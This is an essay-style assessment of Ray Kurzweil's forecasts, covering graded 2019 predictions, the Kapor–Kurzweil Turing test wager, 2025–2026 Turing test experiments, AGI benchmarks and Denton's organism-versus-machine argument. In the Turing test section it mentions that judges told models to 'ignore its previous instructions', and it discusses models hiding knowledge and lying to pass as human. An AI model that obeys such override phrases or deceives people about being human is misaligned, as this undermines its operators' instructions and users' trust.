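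Kurzweil had used the word "commonly" in his forecast about three-dimensional chips, so he needed a different defense. In January 2010 he claimed that "many if not most" chips being made were three-dimensional. By October he had limited this claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He also cited a forecast that chips stacked vertically by one leading method would make up 6 percent of the market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum quoted a similar projection to show that three-dimensional chips were still a niche product.

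Even sympathetic graders struggled to judge forecasts like these. Readers of the LessWrong post *Kurzweil's predictions* argued over the forecast that "cables are disappearing". One thought a microphone built into a phone shouldn't count, since nobody expects it to have a cable. That left headsets, and the same reader did not know whether wireless ones outsold the wired ones people use for gaming.

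A similar dispute arose over the forecast that by 2019 computers would be "largely invisible", embedded in walls, tables, clothing, jewelry and bodies. Of the 30 people who graded it, 27 chose "false" or "weakly false" and none chose "true". Another reader found this unjustifiable, because there are tiny computers in car keys, toothbrushes and charging cables. This reader was counting any object that contains a chip, but the graders were probably thinking of computers that people knowingly use.

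Luu's rule that every part of a forecast must be true explains much of the gap between the 7 percent score and the volunteers' scores. Luu failed the forecast that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, noting that it required both. Neural networks by then ran speech recognition, translation and photo search for huge numbers of people, but genetic algorithms remained a specialty. A grader who allowed partial credit would have called this a fairly impressive forecast for 1999.

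Luu also argues that people misread the 2019 assessment, because 12 percent is the share of individual judgments that were "true", not the share of forecasts. If you average the grades for each forecast and round to the nearest whole number, only 3 of the 105 forecasts are rated true. That count is correct, but the same method rates only 32 false, or 30 percent, although 52 percent of the individual judgments were "false". Averaging lowers both shares, because a forecast needs near-unanimous grades to end up at either extreme.

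### The translating telephone

Kurzweil's forecast of a translating telephone illustrates most of these disagreements. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the 1999 book described a telephone, to be perfected within ten years, that would let you speak English to a Japanese friend, who would hear Japanese in your voice.

Kurzweil conceded that nobody was selling a translating telephone in June 2009. But he had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008, and by the end of 2009 several smartphone apps could translate speech, including Jibbigo, which translated between English and Spanish. He pointed out that he had forecast common rather than universal use, and granted that people could argue about how common it was. Rennie was unimpressed, and remarked that anyone who had planned a business around widespread speech translation could be in trouble.

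Luu judged in 2022 that translation technology had been basically hopeless in 2010 and was still only good enough to help a tourist get around. Kurzweil's later version of the forecast was that by 2019 translating machines would be much better and routinely used in conversations. Luu still counted this as correct because it was almost meaningless, since nobody doubted that machine translation would improve in twenty years.

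The forecast in its original form came true sixteen years late, in August 2025, when Google released the Pixel 10. The phone translates calls as people speak and imitates the speaker's voice. Its languages include English and Japanese.

### Which subjects went well and badly?

The 2020 assessors were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected through lenses worn on the eye, so realistic that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. He had also expected a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available and popular for medical examinations and for sex, where he thought people would often prefer it even when their partner was nearby.

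These five mistakes are really one large error about virtual reality. Nobody can prefer using equipment that produces convincing sights and sensations if it isn't widely available. Dividing the forecast into separate statements made the error look like several, and would have multiplied a success in the same way.

Kurzweil's forecasts about the human body were also poor. He predicted that life expectancy would pass one hundred by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) reports that the US figure was 78.9 years and had recently fallen three years in a row. Luu accepted his forecast that implants for deaf people would be widely used, but only because their use had grown slowly and steadily since before 1999. Kurzweil also made the more ambitious prediction that implants would let blind people see and paralyzed people walk, but such implants did not come close to the everyday use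 he described.

Computer hardware improved enormously, but not in the way he expected. He had forecast that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be widely used as circuits, but chips are still made of silicon. The $1,000 computer he predicted, with the power of a brain, was also well behind schedule.

The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was that "the existence of the human underclass continues as an issue". This sounds like an easy prediction, but Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected technology to bring utopian changes. The next best, at 1.4, was more impressive. Kurzweil wrote that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political issue, with "practically every move stored in a database somewhere". He wrote this in 1999, when most people had no smartphone and Google was a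 year old.

The privacy forecast depended only on cheaper storage and wider use of networks, both already under way. The virtual reality forecasts depended on new equipment and on people liking to wear it. This difference may matter more to a forecast's accuracy than its subject does. One reader looked for underlying patterns in the 2020 grades using a statistical method called principal component analysis. The strongest pattern explained only 14 percent of the variation, so the forecasts don't sort neatly into a few good and bad groups.

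### AI and language since 2019

A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Accurate speech recognition, live captions for deaf people and usable translation apps had arrived within the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone extrapolating from the language software of 1999 would have expected them.

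Since then several of his failed forecasts about AI have come true. He wrote that by 2019 people would communicate with computers as they would with a human assistant, "both verbally and through visual expression". *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* found nothing closer to an interactive on-screen figure than a video game character who offers a choice of five written replies. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* still marked the forecast wrong, calling ChatGPT close to natural conversation but "a pathological liar" with no knowledge of events after 2021. By the end of 2024 people could talk to ChatGPT aloud and show it things through a phone's camera. The technology can now do what he forecast, although many people still prefer to type.

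Kurzweil also expected computers to be making their own art and music by 2019. Luu wrote in 2022 that this was perhaps technically true in 2019 but not even close in spirit. Image generators reached the public that year, and programs that compose complete songs followed within two years. Kurzweil also predicted that people would begin to have deep relationships with artificial personalities. That has come true too, and Digital Watch lists AI companions among his successes.

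Other forecasts had still not come true by December 2026. People do not dictate most of their text, as he expected they would by 2009. Simulated teachers do not do most of the teaching, and most purchases do not involve a conversation with a simulated person. Computers drive taxis in some cities, but people still do most of the driving, and no country has banned people from driving unassisted on its highways.

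Kurzweil's successful forecasts are mostly about what AI can do, while the failures mostly concern how far people have rearranged their lives around it. He was too quick to assume that a technology would become the normal way of doing things once it worked. That mistake matters less for his 2029 forecast, which concerns only what machines can do.

### Is he right but late?

These recent successes seem to support a popular defense of Kurzweil, that he sees what is coming but expects it about ten years too soon. One version, from a discussion thread, is "Kurzweil's 2009 is our 2019". If this defense is right, most of his forecasts for 2019 should come true by 2029.

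A reader of the 2020 assessment suggested instead that Kurzweil expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. A forecast made in 1999 for 2019 would then come true in 2039, after forty years rather than twenty. The reader gave this idea a 25 percent chance of being right and the ten-year delay only 15 percent. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, with some forecasts right, some premature and some wrong.

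Kurzweil made his forecasts for 2009 ten years ahead, so a ten-year delay and a doubling of the time would both put them in 2019, and they can't be used to choose between the two ideas. Some of them count against both ideas because they were still wrong in 2019. People did not dictate most of their text or drive on intelligent roads, and animated virtual salespeople did not handle most routine purchases.

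The translating telephone took 26 years instead of 10, which made it sixteen years late. Natural conversation with computers and AI-made art and music took about 23 to 25 years instead of 20, so they were only three to five years late. If Kurzweil's dates were always ten years too early, or if he always expected things to take half as long as they did, the forecasts for 2019 should have been at least ten years late. A better explanation is that these forecasts all depended on the same advance. Once large neural networks could handle language, sound and images well, forecasts with quite different dates came true within a few years of one another.

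Kurzweil's score should rise by 2029 even if his dates were no better than guesses, because most of the forecasts describe technologies that will stay in use once they arrive. A higher score would therefore not be enough to vindicate him. New graders would need to apply the old rules to the same 105 statements, and someone would also have to record the year each one came true. If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, nearly all the useful forecasts should be true by 2029, including those about touch, implants and lifespan. If only the AI forecasts have improved by then, that explanation will have failed. He might still be expecting change to happen twice as fast as it does, but that could not be tested until 2039.

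A ten-year delay would move Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI to 2039, while doubling the thirty years he allowed in 1999 would move it to 2059. Being late is a more serious fault by his own standards than his defenders suggest, because he says that most inventors fail by getting the timing wrong.

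## Will his forecast for 2029 come true?

By the easiest version of the Turing test, Kurzweil's forecast came true in 2025, when language models fooled ordinary judges in short text conversations. No model has yet taken the much longer test in a wager he made in 2002. As of December 2026, AI still can't do every cognitive task that an educated person can, which is his other standard.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

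Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* in April 2002. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the people may invent their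 life stories.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the computer and three human candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the human candidates.

The ranking is harder to pass than the vote. Suppose the judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a computer but can only guess which. Each judge will call the computer human three times out of four, so it will convince at least two of the three judges about 84 percent of the time. To pass the ranking, it has to seem about as human as a typical person. If the judges always rank their suspected machine last, any computer that passes the ranking will also win the vote.

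The rules don't specify whether the computer has to pass one trial, most of them or all of them. Even a perfect imitation could fail a trial through bad luck, so the committee's decision on this point could settle the bet. Kurzweil can call for an early session if he raises the money, but the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029.

The wager is still open. Its page listed no winner in April 2026, and there is no sign that either man has conceded since.

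### Kapor's reasons and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor accepted that a computer might one day get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought conversation was different because it can turn to anything in human experience. People have bodies and live in constant contact with their surroundings. Their emotions shape what they can think, and they are conscious of themselves. A computer has none of this, he argued, so a smart judge could expose it by asking about the experiences that make people human.

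Kapor also attacked Kurzweil's plan to have machines learn by reading. People learn mainly from experience, and he argued that most of what they learn this way is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A machine won't find this knowledge in a library if nobody has written it down. A machine that learned by reading would know many facts, but its lack of tacit knowledge would still reveal that it was a machine.

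Kapor also doubted that the brain works like a computer. Scientists had once compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the computer comparison to become outdated too. He pointed out that hormones regulate emotion, which affects thought, and said nobody knew whether information processing alone could account for what people do when they are conscious.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered these points one by one. He said machines would have bodies too, both real and virtual. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, and called responding to it the most complex thing people do, but saw no reason why researchers couldn't understand the biology behind it. The hormone system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. The test measures performance, so a machine would need only the abilities that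 go with consciousness, such as modeling itself and other people. (Whether it would also have inner experience is a separate question.)

Kurzweil thought Kapor's strongest point was that most experience doesn't come from books. He answered that AI systems would learn by dealing with people directly and watching them interact online. He also conceded that a machine would have to invent a human past and defend it under questioning, which is hard even for people. He concluded that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass a valid test, and said he was betting that one would.

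### The Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported the first experiments in which an AI system passed the three-way version of the test, where a judge questions a person and a machine at the same time. Each judge typed to both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. They took turns as judges and contestants in 1,023 games.

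The most successful prompt told a model to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With that prompt, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent. When the prompt did not describe a character, the same models won only 36 and 38 percent. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent, so the judges did better than guessing when the imitation was poor.

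In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a study with 15-minute conversations to see whether judges needed more time. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

These results count against Kapor's argument about experience, because asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models were trained on so much writing about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People seem to have written enough about their experience for a machine with no body to discuss it convincingly, at least for a few minutes.

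Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but the judges got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in 3 games. However, 36 games are too few to rule out a substantial advantage for the judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared transcripts of real and generated group discussions, without being able to ask questions, and picked out the real ones 61 percent of the time.

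Speech is still much harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of spoken dialogues, and none of the nine systems they tested passed. Their listeners recognized human speakers of English as human 87 percent of the time, but judged no machine voice human as much as 40 percent of the time. This doesn't affect the wager, which uses only text.

None of the text experiments comes close to the wager's conditions, as a comparison with the work of Jones and Bergen shows.

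| | Short studies | Longer study | The wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes, shared by two candidates | 15 minutes, shared by two candidates | 2 hours for each of four candidates |
| Judges | Students and paid volunteers | Paid volunteers | Three people the committee picks |
| Human contestants | Other participants | Other participants | Three people the committee picks |
| Result needed | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance | Two of three votes, and a median rank at least equal to two of the three people's |

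Even in the longer study, each candidate got only about seven and a half minutes of the judge's time, a sixteenth of what the wager allows. Weak evidence suggests that more time helps the judge. Among volunteers from Prolific, Llama won 65 percent of the five-minute games but 56 percent of the 15-minute ones, a drop that could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen say researchers have yet to try tests lasting an hour or more, expert judges, or rewards for good judging. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions in an invented life story, which Kurzweil saw as the machine's special difficulty.

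Kurzweil's forecast came true four years early if a short conversation with an untrained judge is enough, but he has never accepted such an easy test. In 2014 contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

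### Can a machine be too capable or too honest to pass?

Some of the most accurate judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments recognized the person by what the person didn't know. One said of a contestant, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass as human, a machine therefore has to hide its knowledge, as Kurzweil expected. It also has to avoid answering too quickly, so Jones and Bergen delayed each of the models' messages according to its length.

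Only 12 percent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and they often based their verdicts on writing style. Bergen is quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* as saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

Llama 3.1 passed the short version of the test but could not do most educated people's jobs, which is awkward for Kurzweil's claim that tricks can't get a machine through a properly designed test. He can fairly reply that the short test wasn't properly designed, since the wager's rules have always required far longer interviews. But nobody has shown that longer interviews would test intelligence rather than the ability to keep playing a part for longer.

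A machine might also fail the test because its makers have trained it to be honest. Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models". A commenter on the prediction market question *AGI When?* argues that no one will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules.

The commenter is probably too confident. GPT-5, a commercial product, played its part for 15 minutes with only a prompt. Anyone can download and retrain Llama, so a builder who wanted to win could train a version to stay in character. The wager's rules let Kurzweil select or provide the computer. Defending the character against skilled judges is harder, because the most effective tactics in the experiments included typing nonsense and telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

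Another comment on the same question suggests that one of the men might concede without a test. Kapor could decide that AI is clearly intelligent enough, even if no available system will pretend to be human. The two men may also change the rules by agreement if the rules prove unfair or inconsistent with Turing's aim of measuring intelligence. But under the rules as written, a machine fails even if its only fault is seeming too clever, and Kapor does not have to give up that advantage.

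Success with 2025 models makes it likely that by 2029 someone could build a machine that could pass the test. Kurzweil's chance of winning the bet is lower, because someone also has to prepare the machine for the test and the committee has to run it properly and in time.

### Any cognitive task an educated person can do

AI is now better at mathematics than almost everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, a model that had already helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. It scored 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover.

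Scores are lower on tests that resemble office work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The leading model also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* places Astra first on Epoch AI's general capability index but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

The best evidence that AI has not reached Kurzweil's standard comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that they and their colleagues at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade human work. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

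In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the institute's standard for its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the capability index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

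Results on freelance work are similar. Human graders for the Remote Labor Index compare AI's work on real projects, such as architectural drawings and animation, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had matched or beaten the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from a best score of 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. Newer models may do better, but reaching nearly all projects would take a much larger jump than any so far.

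These tests are in one way stricter than Kurzweil's definition. Most educated people can't animate a film or produce an architect's drawings, so a machine that fails at these might still match any particular person. The faults Hong found are harder to dismiss, because many educated people routinely check a first attempt and notice what matters in their jobs.

Kurzweil's date could therefore turn out early, late or right, depending on how strictly one reads his definition:

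- If AI only has to match an educated person on most short, clearly stated tasks done at a computer, it has probably succeeded already, and 2029 was too late a date.
- If it has to do an ordinary professional's whole job without close supervision, it hasn't succeeded yet. The best score on Epoch AI's tasks rose 17 points within a month, which makes 2029 plausible, though the last few points may be the hardest.
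- If "any cognitive task" has no exceptions, systems as uneven as today's could keep failing somewhere well after 2029, so his date would probably be too early.

Kurzweil's standard may be far higher than the one he gave Marcus in 2024. TeamDay's *Why Ray Kurzweil's 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing*, a summary of a podcast interview, says that his definition requires expertise across thousands of fields. Few people are expert in more than one or two.

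### Who thinks AGI is already here?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models extensively, is slightly more cautious and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because its abilities are so uneven (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

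*The Fabled Fable 5*, a June 2026 newsletter from AGI Friday, takes the opposite view. Its writer once believed that only AGI could do what current models do, and admits to having been "profoundly wrong". The writer now expects AGI to upend everyone's lives, and says this hasn't happened. Marcus predicted in 2024 that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They have also argued that AGI is not a milestone. If they are right, a machine could meet Kurzweil's standard in 2029 with little visible effect that year.

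Much of this disagreement is about what AGI means. Brockman and AGI Friday could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one judges a model by its abilities and the other by its effects on the world. Kurzweil's definition refers only to abilities, so the lack of an economic upheaval doesn't count against him.

### What forecasters and Kurzweil expect

The latest available forecasts for the wager date from 2025, before the strongest current models appeared. In October, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a Metaculus question with 525 forecasters, showed an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less sure. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 percent in July, and a similar question, listed beside *Which AI model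 will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52 percent by November.

The July question pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders must allow for the chance that the test never takes place or goes wrong. But forecasts on Metaculus itself also conflict. Metaculus (2022) asks when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. In October 2025 the median answer was May 10, 2029, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of that year, much less than 85 percent. The forecasters' middle range ran from November 2026 to October 2033. They were surer about the longer term, and gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040.

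Forecasters may have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

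That record is a reason to raise the 2025 forecasts somewhat, but it is stronger evidence about benchmarks than about the wager. Even a fast-improving AI won't win the bet unless someone enters it, and AI systems that score highly in mathematics don't yet do reliable work at Epoch AI.

Kurzweil has not changed his date. While promoting his 2024 book, he told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was starting to look like "a conservative view". In the more recent interview, which TeamDay had summarized by June 2026, he said, "I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He mentioned Elon Musk's forecast of 2026 and said that AI that year would remind people of AGI but not really convince them.

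He added that by 2029 "I think everyone will accept it". This forecasts people's opinions as well as machines' abilities, and it is bolder than his 1999 forecast that people would still be arguing in 2029 about whether machines had equaled human intelligence. The 1999 version looks more likely to be right, since OpenAI's president has already announced AGI while other close observers deny that it has arrived.

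## Why did Michael Denton say that organisms are not machines, and what did Kurzweil answer?

Every forecast about 2029 depends on the assumption that a machine could in principle think as well as a person. The biochemist Michael Denton, then at the University of Otago in New Zealand, rejected that assumption. He argued that living things have powers and a kind of internal order that no machine has, and that a machine without them is unlikely to think consciously. Kurzweil replied that engineers can use the design principles of living things and have already begun to do so.

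### The debate and its publisher

The exchange began at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe in the fall of 1998, shortly before Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski recalls moderating a discussion of the book there in his essay *Are We Spiritual Machines? Are We Machines at All?* The philosopher Jay Richards later edited a collection of essays on the dispute, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI* (2002). Kurzweil wrote the opening chapter and replied to each of his critics, who included Denton, Searle, Dembski and the biologist Thomas Ray.

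The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, published the collection. It promotes intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this claim. Denton is a senior fellow at the institute, and his book *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985) had inspired some leaders of the intelligent design movement. He was also openly sympathetic to vitalism, the view that living things have properties that no mechanical account can capture.

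Denton's argument against Kurzweil doesn't depend on intelligent design and fits rather awkwardly with it. Supporters of design often compare the parts of a cell to machines, because machines have makers. Denton thinks that comparison is a mistake, and readers can judge his reasons without accepting anything else the institute publishes.

### Powers that machines lacked

Denton opens his chapter, *Organism and Machine: The Flawed Analogy*, by granting that Kurzweil's conclusion follows if organisms are like machines in every important respect. The brain would then be one kind of thinking machine, and engineers should eventually be able to build another. Denton therefore attacks the analogy and does not dispute Kurzweil's curves.

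Denton begins with what organisms can do. Organisms from bacteria to elephants copy themselves. They change form, as when the descendants of one egg cell become blood cells and neurons. They regenerate, as when a newt regrows a lost leg or a twig grows into a tree. They also assemble themselves without a factory. To show how strange these powers would be in a machine, he asks readers to imagine a television that turns into a microwave oven, or a jumbo jet chopped into random pieces that each grow into a small but complete jet.

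Denton was right that no machine in 2002 could do such things. But he also claimed that nobody had conceived of a self-replicating machine, though the mathematician John von Neumann had done so half a century earlier. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, von Neumann had proposed a general architecture for one by 1948. He adapted it from Turing's universal computing machine, but his machine's output was made of the same materials as the machine itself.

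Von Neumann's design has four parts. A constructor, A, builds whatever a description tells it to build. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of all three, written here as D(A+B+C). The controller first has the constructor follow the description, which produces a new A, B and C. It then has the copier duplicate the description and gives the duplicate to the new machine:

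(A + B + C) + D(A+B+C) → two copies of (A + B + C) + D(A+B+C)

Von Neumann's scheme uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann devised it five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

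Engineers later tried to turn the theory into plans. Freitas (1981) described a factory on the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", a design from a 1980 NASA summer study. He also considered whether the factory could supply all the materials for its own parts, since a machine that has to import some materials can't fully copy itself. The study's report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), assumed that machines can in theory duplicate themselves and focused on the engineering. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes the study's conclusion that the idea involved "no fundamental inconsistencies or insoluble paradoxes".

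Nobody built the lunar factory, so Denton could still say that the plans proved little about real machines. But the plans do show that self-replication is an engineering problem whose solution is known in outline, so it is poor evidence that organisms differ in kind from machines.

### Parts that form one another

Denton's second argument concerns how organisms are organized, and it comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant gave the example of a tree. A tree produces other trees, and it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree makes its leaves, but it dies if it keeps losing them.

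A watch differs from an organism because its wheels move one another but don't make one another. It also doesn't produce more watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. Kant concluded that an organism "is then not a mere machine", because a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has the power to form its own material.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that Kant set two conditions for what he called a natural purpose. Each part must be there because of its role in the whole, as in a watch or a tree. The parts must also be causes and effects of one another's form, which is true only of the tree. Denton claims that the parts of organisms form one another in this way and the parts of machines don't.

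His best example is a protein. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that lets it do its job. The shape of each stretch depends partly on which other stretches end up beside it, and their shapes depend on it in turn. In a 1996 experiment that supports him, Daniel Minor and Peter Kim designed a sequence of 11 amino acids that formed a spiral at one place in a small protein and a nearly straight strand at another.

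This makes it very hard to work out a protein's shape from its sequence. Suppose each of 100 amino acids could take three positions. If each one settled independently, a researcher could find the shape by checking 3 × 100 = 300 possibilities. If any of them can affect any other, there are 3<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Denton pointed out that nobody had yet solved the problem for even a 100-component protein. He inferred that engineers can't build an organic whole from independent modules and that the whole "must be specified together in toto".

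The interdependence is real, but proteins can still be explained mechanically. Denton describes his opponents as believing that biologists can learn everything about an organism by studying its parts in isolation, as with the cogs of a watch. But even understanding a watch requires knowing how its spring and gears act on one another. Mechanism requires only that the parts and their interactions explain the whole. A protein fits that description well, however hard the calculation is, because its amino acids attract and repel one another through ordinary physical forces.

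Denton had also written that even the most exhaustive analysis of genes and amino acid sequences could not reveal a protein's structure. But when he and Kurzweil discussed protein folding, Denton agreed that researchers would solve it, perhaps within a decade. (By 2020, AI programs could accurately predict the shapes of most single proteins.) Unless "solve" means something much weaker than predicting the structure, the two statements contradict each other, and the admission hurts Denton's case more than Kurzweil seems to have noticed.

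### Does Kant support Denton?

Kant supports Denton's description of organisms but not his conclusion that organisms and machines "belong to different categories of being". Kant thought no human could hope to understand how even a blade of grass comes about through mechanical causes alone, but he put this down to the limits of human understanding. He wrote that a higher kind of understanding might find that mechanical causes were enough, and he did not intend his own principle to settle what is possible in nature.

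The philosopher James Kreines takes the same view of the text in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*. On his reading, Kant held that we can't know that organisms really have natural purposes. We are justified in thinking of them that way only as a guide when looking for mechanical explanations. For example, a biologist might ask what a leaf is for, and then look for the chemistry that carries out that function.

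Scholars also disagree about what Kant's watch example shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many believe Kant thought organisms resist mechanical explanation because they produce and maintain themselves. Hannah Ginsborg argues that this can't be the reason, because a clock needs to be explained by its purpose just as much as an organism does. She thinks the contrast with the watch shows only that an organism doesn't owe its form to a designer's intentions. If she is right, Denton is using the example to make a point that Kant didn't use it to make.

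Kant doesn't offer Kurzweil much support either. Kurzweil needs engineers to understand living things well enough to copy their methods, and Kant doubted that human minds could understand them that well. But Kant was writing before Darwin, and he assumed that organisms grow from a special kind of living matter. His pessimism is therefore less persuasive today than his description of the tree.

### Kurzweil's reply

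Kurzweil replied in a chapter whose title states his main point, *Applying Organic Design Principles to Machines Is Not an Analogy But a Sound Strategy*. He shares Denton's admiration for biological design and agrees that most machines of the time were built from neat modules, but he denies that they have to be. He repeated the reply with small changes in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he writes that machines can use the principles of living things and "already are using" them.

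If that is Kurzweil's position, Denton's attack on the analogy only partly applies to it. Kurzweil needs only to find the principles that make brains intelligent and be able to build them into something else, even if organisms differ from existing machines in some important respects.

The two men also disagree about what "machine" means. Kurzweil defines machines as things that derive from human-directed design, while Denton has in mind things that people assemble from separate parts. If a laboratory someday built a living cell from simple chemicals, Kurzweil could call it a machine and Denton could call it an organism. Either way, people would have built something with the powers Denton lists, which is what matters for Kurzweil's forecast.

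Kurzweil next argues that holism is a matter of degree. Biological systems have identifiable parts, from molecules to organs, and by 2005 researchers had modeled how several dozen brain regions process information. They could not have done this if every part of the brain strongly affected every other part. Some machines also have parts so interconnected that nobody can divide them into modules. This is a good answer to the claim that organisms are indivisible wholes, though researchers had modeled only a small share of the brain's regions.

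In the 2002 chapter he also pointed out that software viruses replicate. But a software virus copies only its own code and relies on a computer that people built. Biological viruses also rely on the machinery of cells, so dependence alone doesn't disqualify the example. But Denton was talking about bacteria and elephants, which build their whole bodies out of food. Von Neumann's design would have been a better reply, because it copies the builder along with the instructions.

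Kurzweil replied that proteins could still be modeled even though no one had managed it yet. Researchers had only recently acquired the tools to see protein shapes in three dimensions. He estimated that modeling the forces between the atoms would take about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, and noted that in late 2004 IBM introduced a supercomputer capable of about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. He was right that a failure so far is weak evidence of impossibility, but answering an objection doesn't give a reason to expect success. For that, he relied on his exponential trends.

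Kurzweil then argued, more importantly, that building an artificial brain may not require anyone to fold a protein. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book, he gave two examples of brain implants that already worked without doing so, cochlear implants and a device for Parkinson's disease. These show that electronics can exchange useful signals with living neurons, but not that they can replace the neurons that do the thinking. A cochlear implant only delivers sound to the auditory nerve, and the brain still has to interpret it.

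### Can a genetic algorithm answer Kant?

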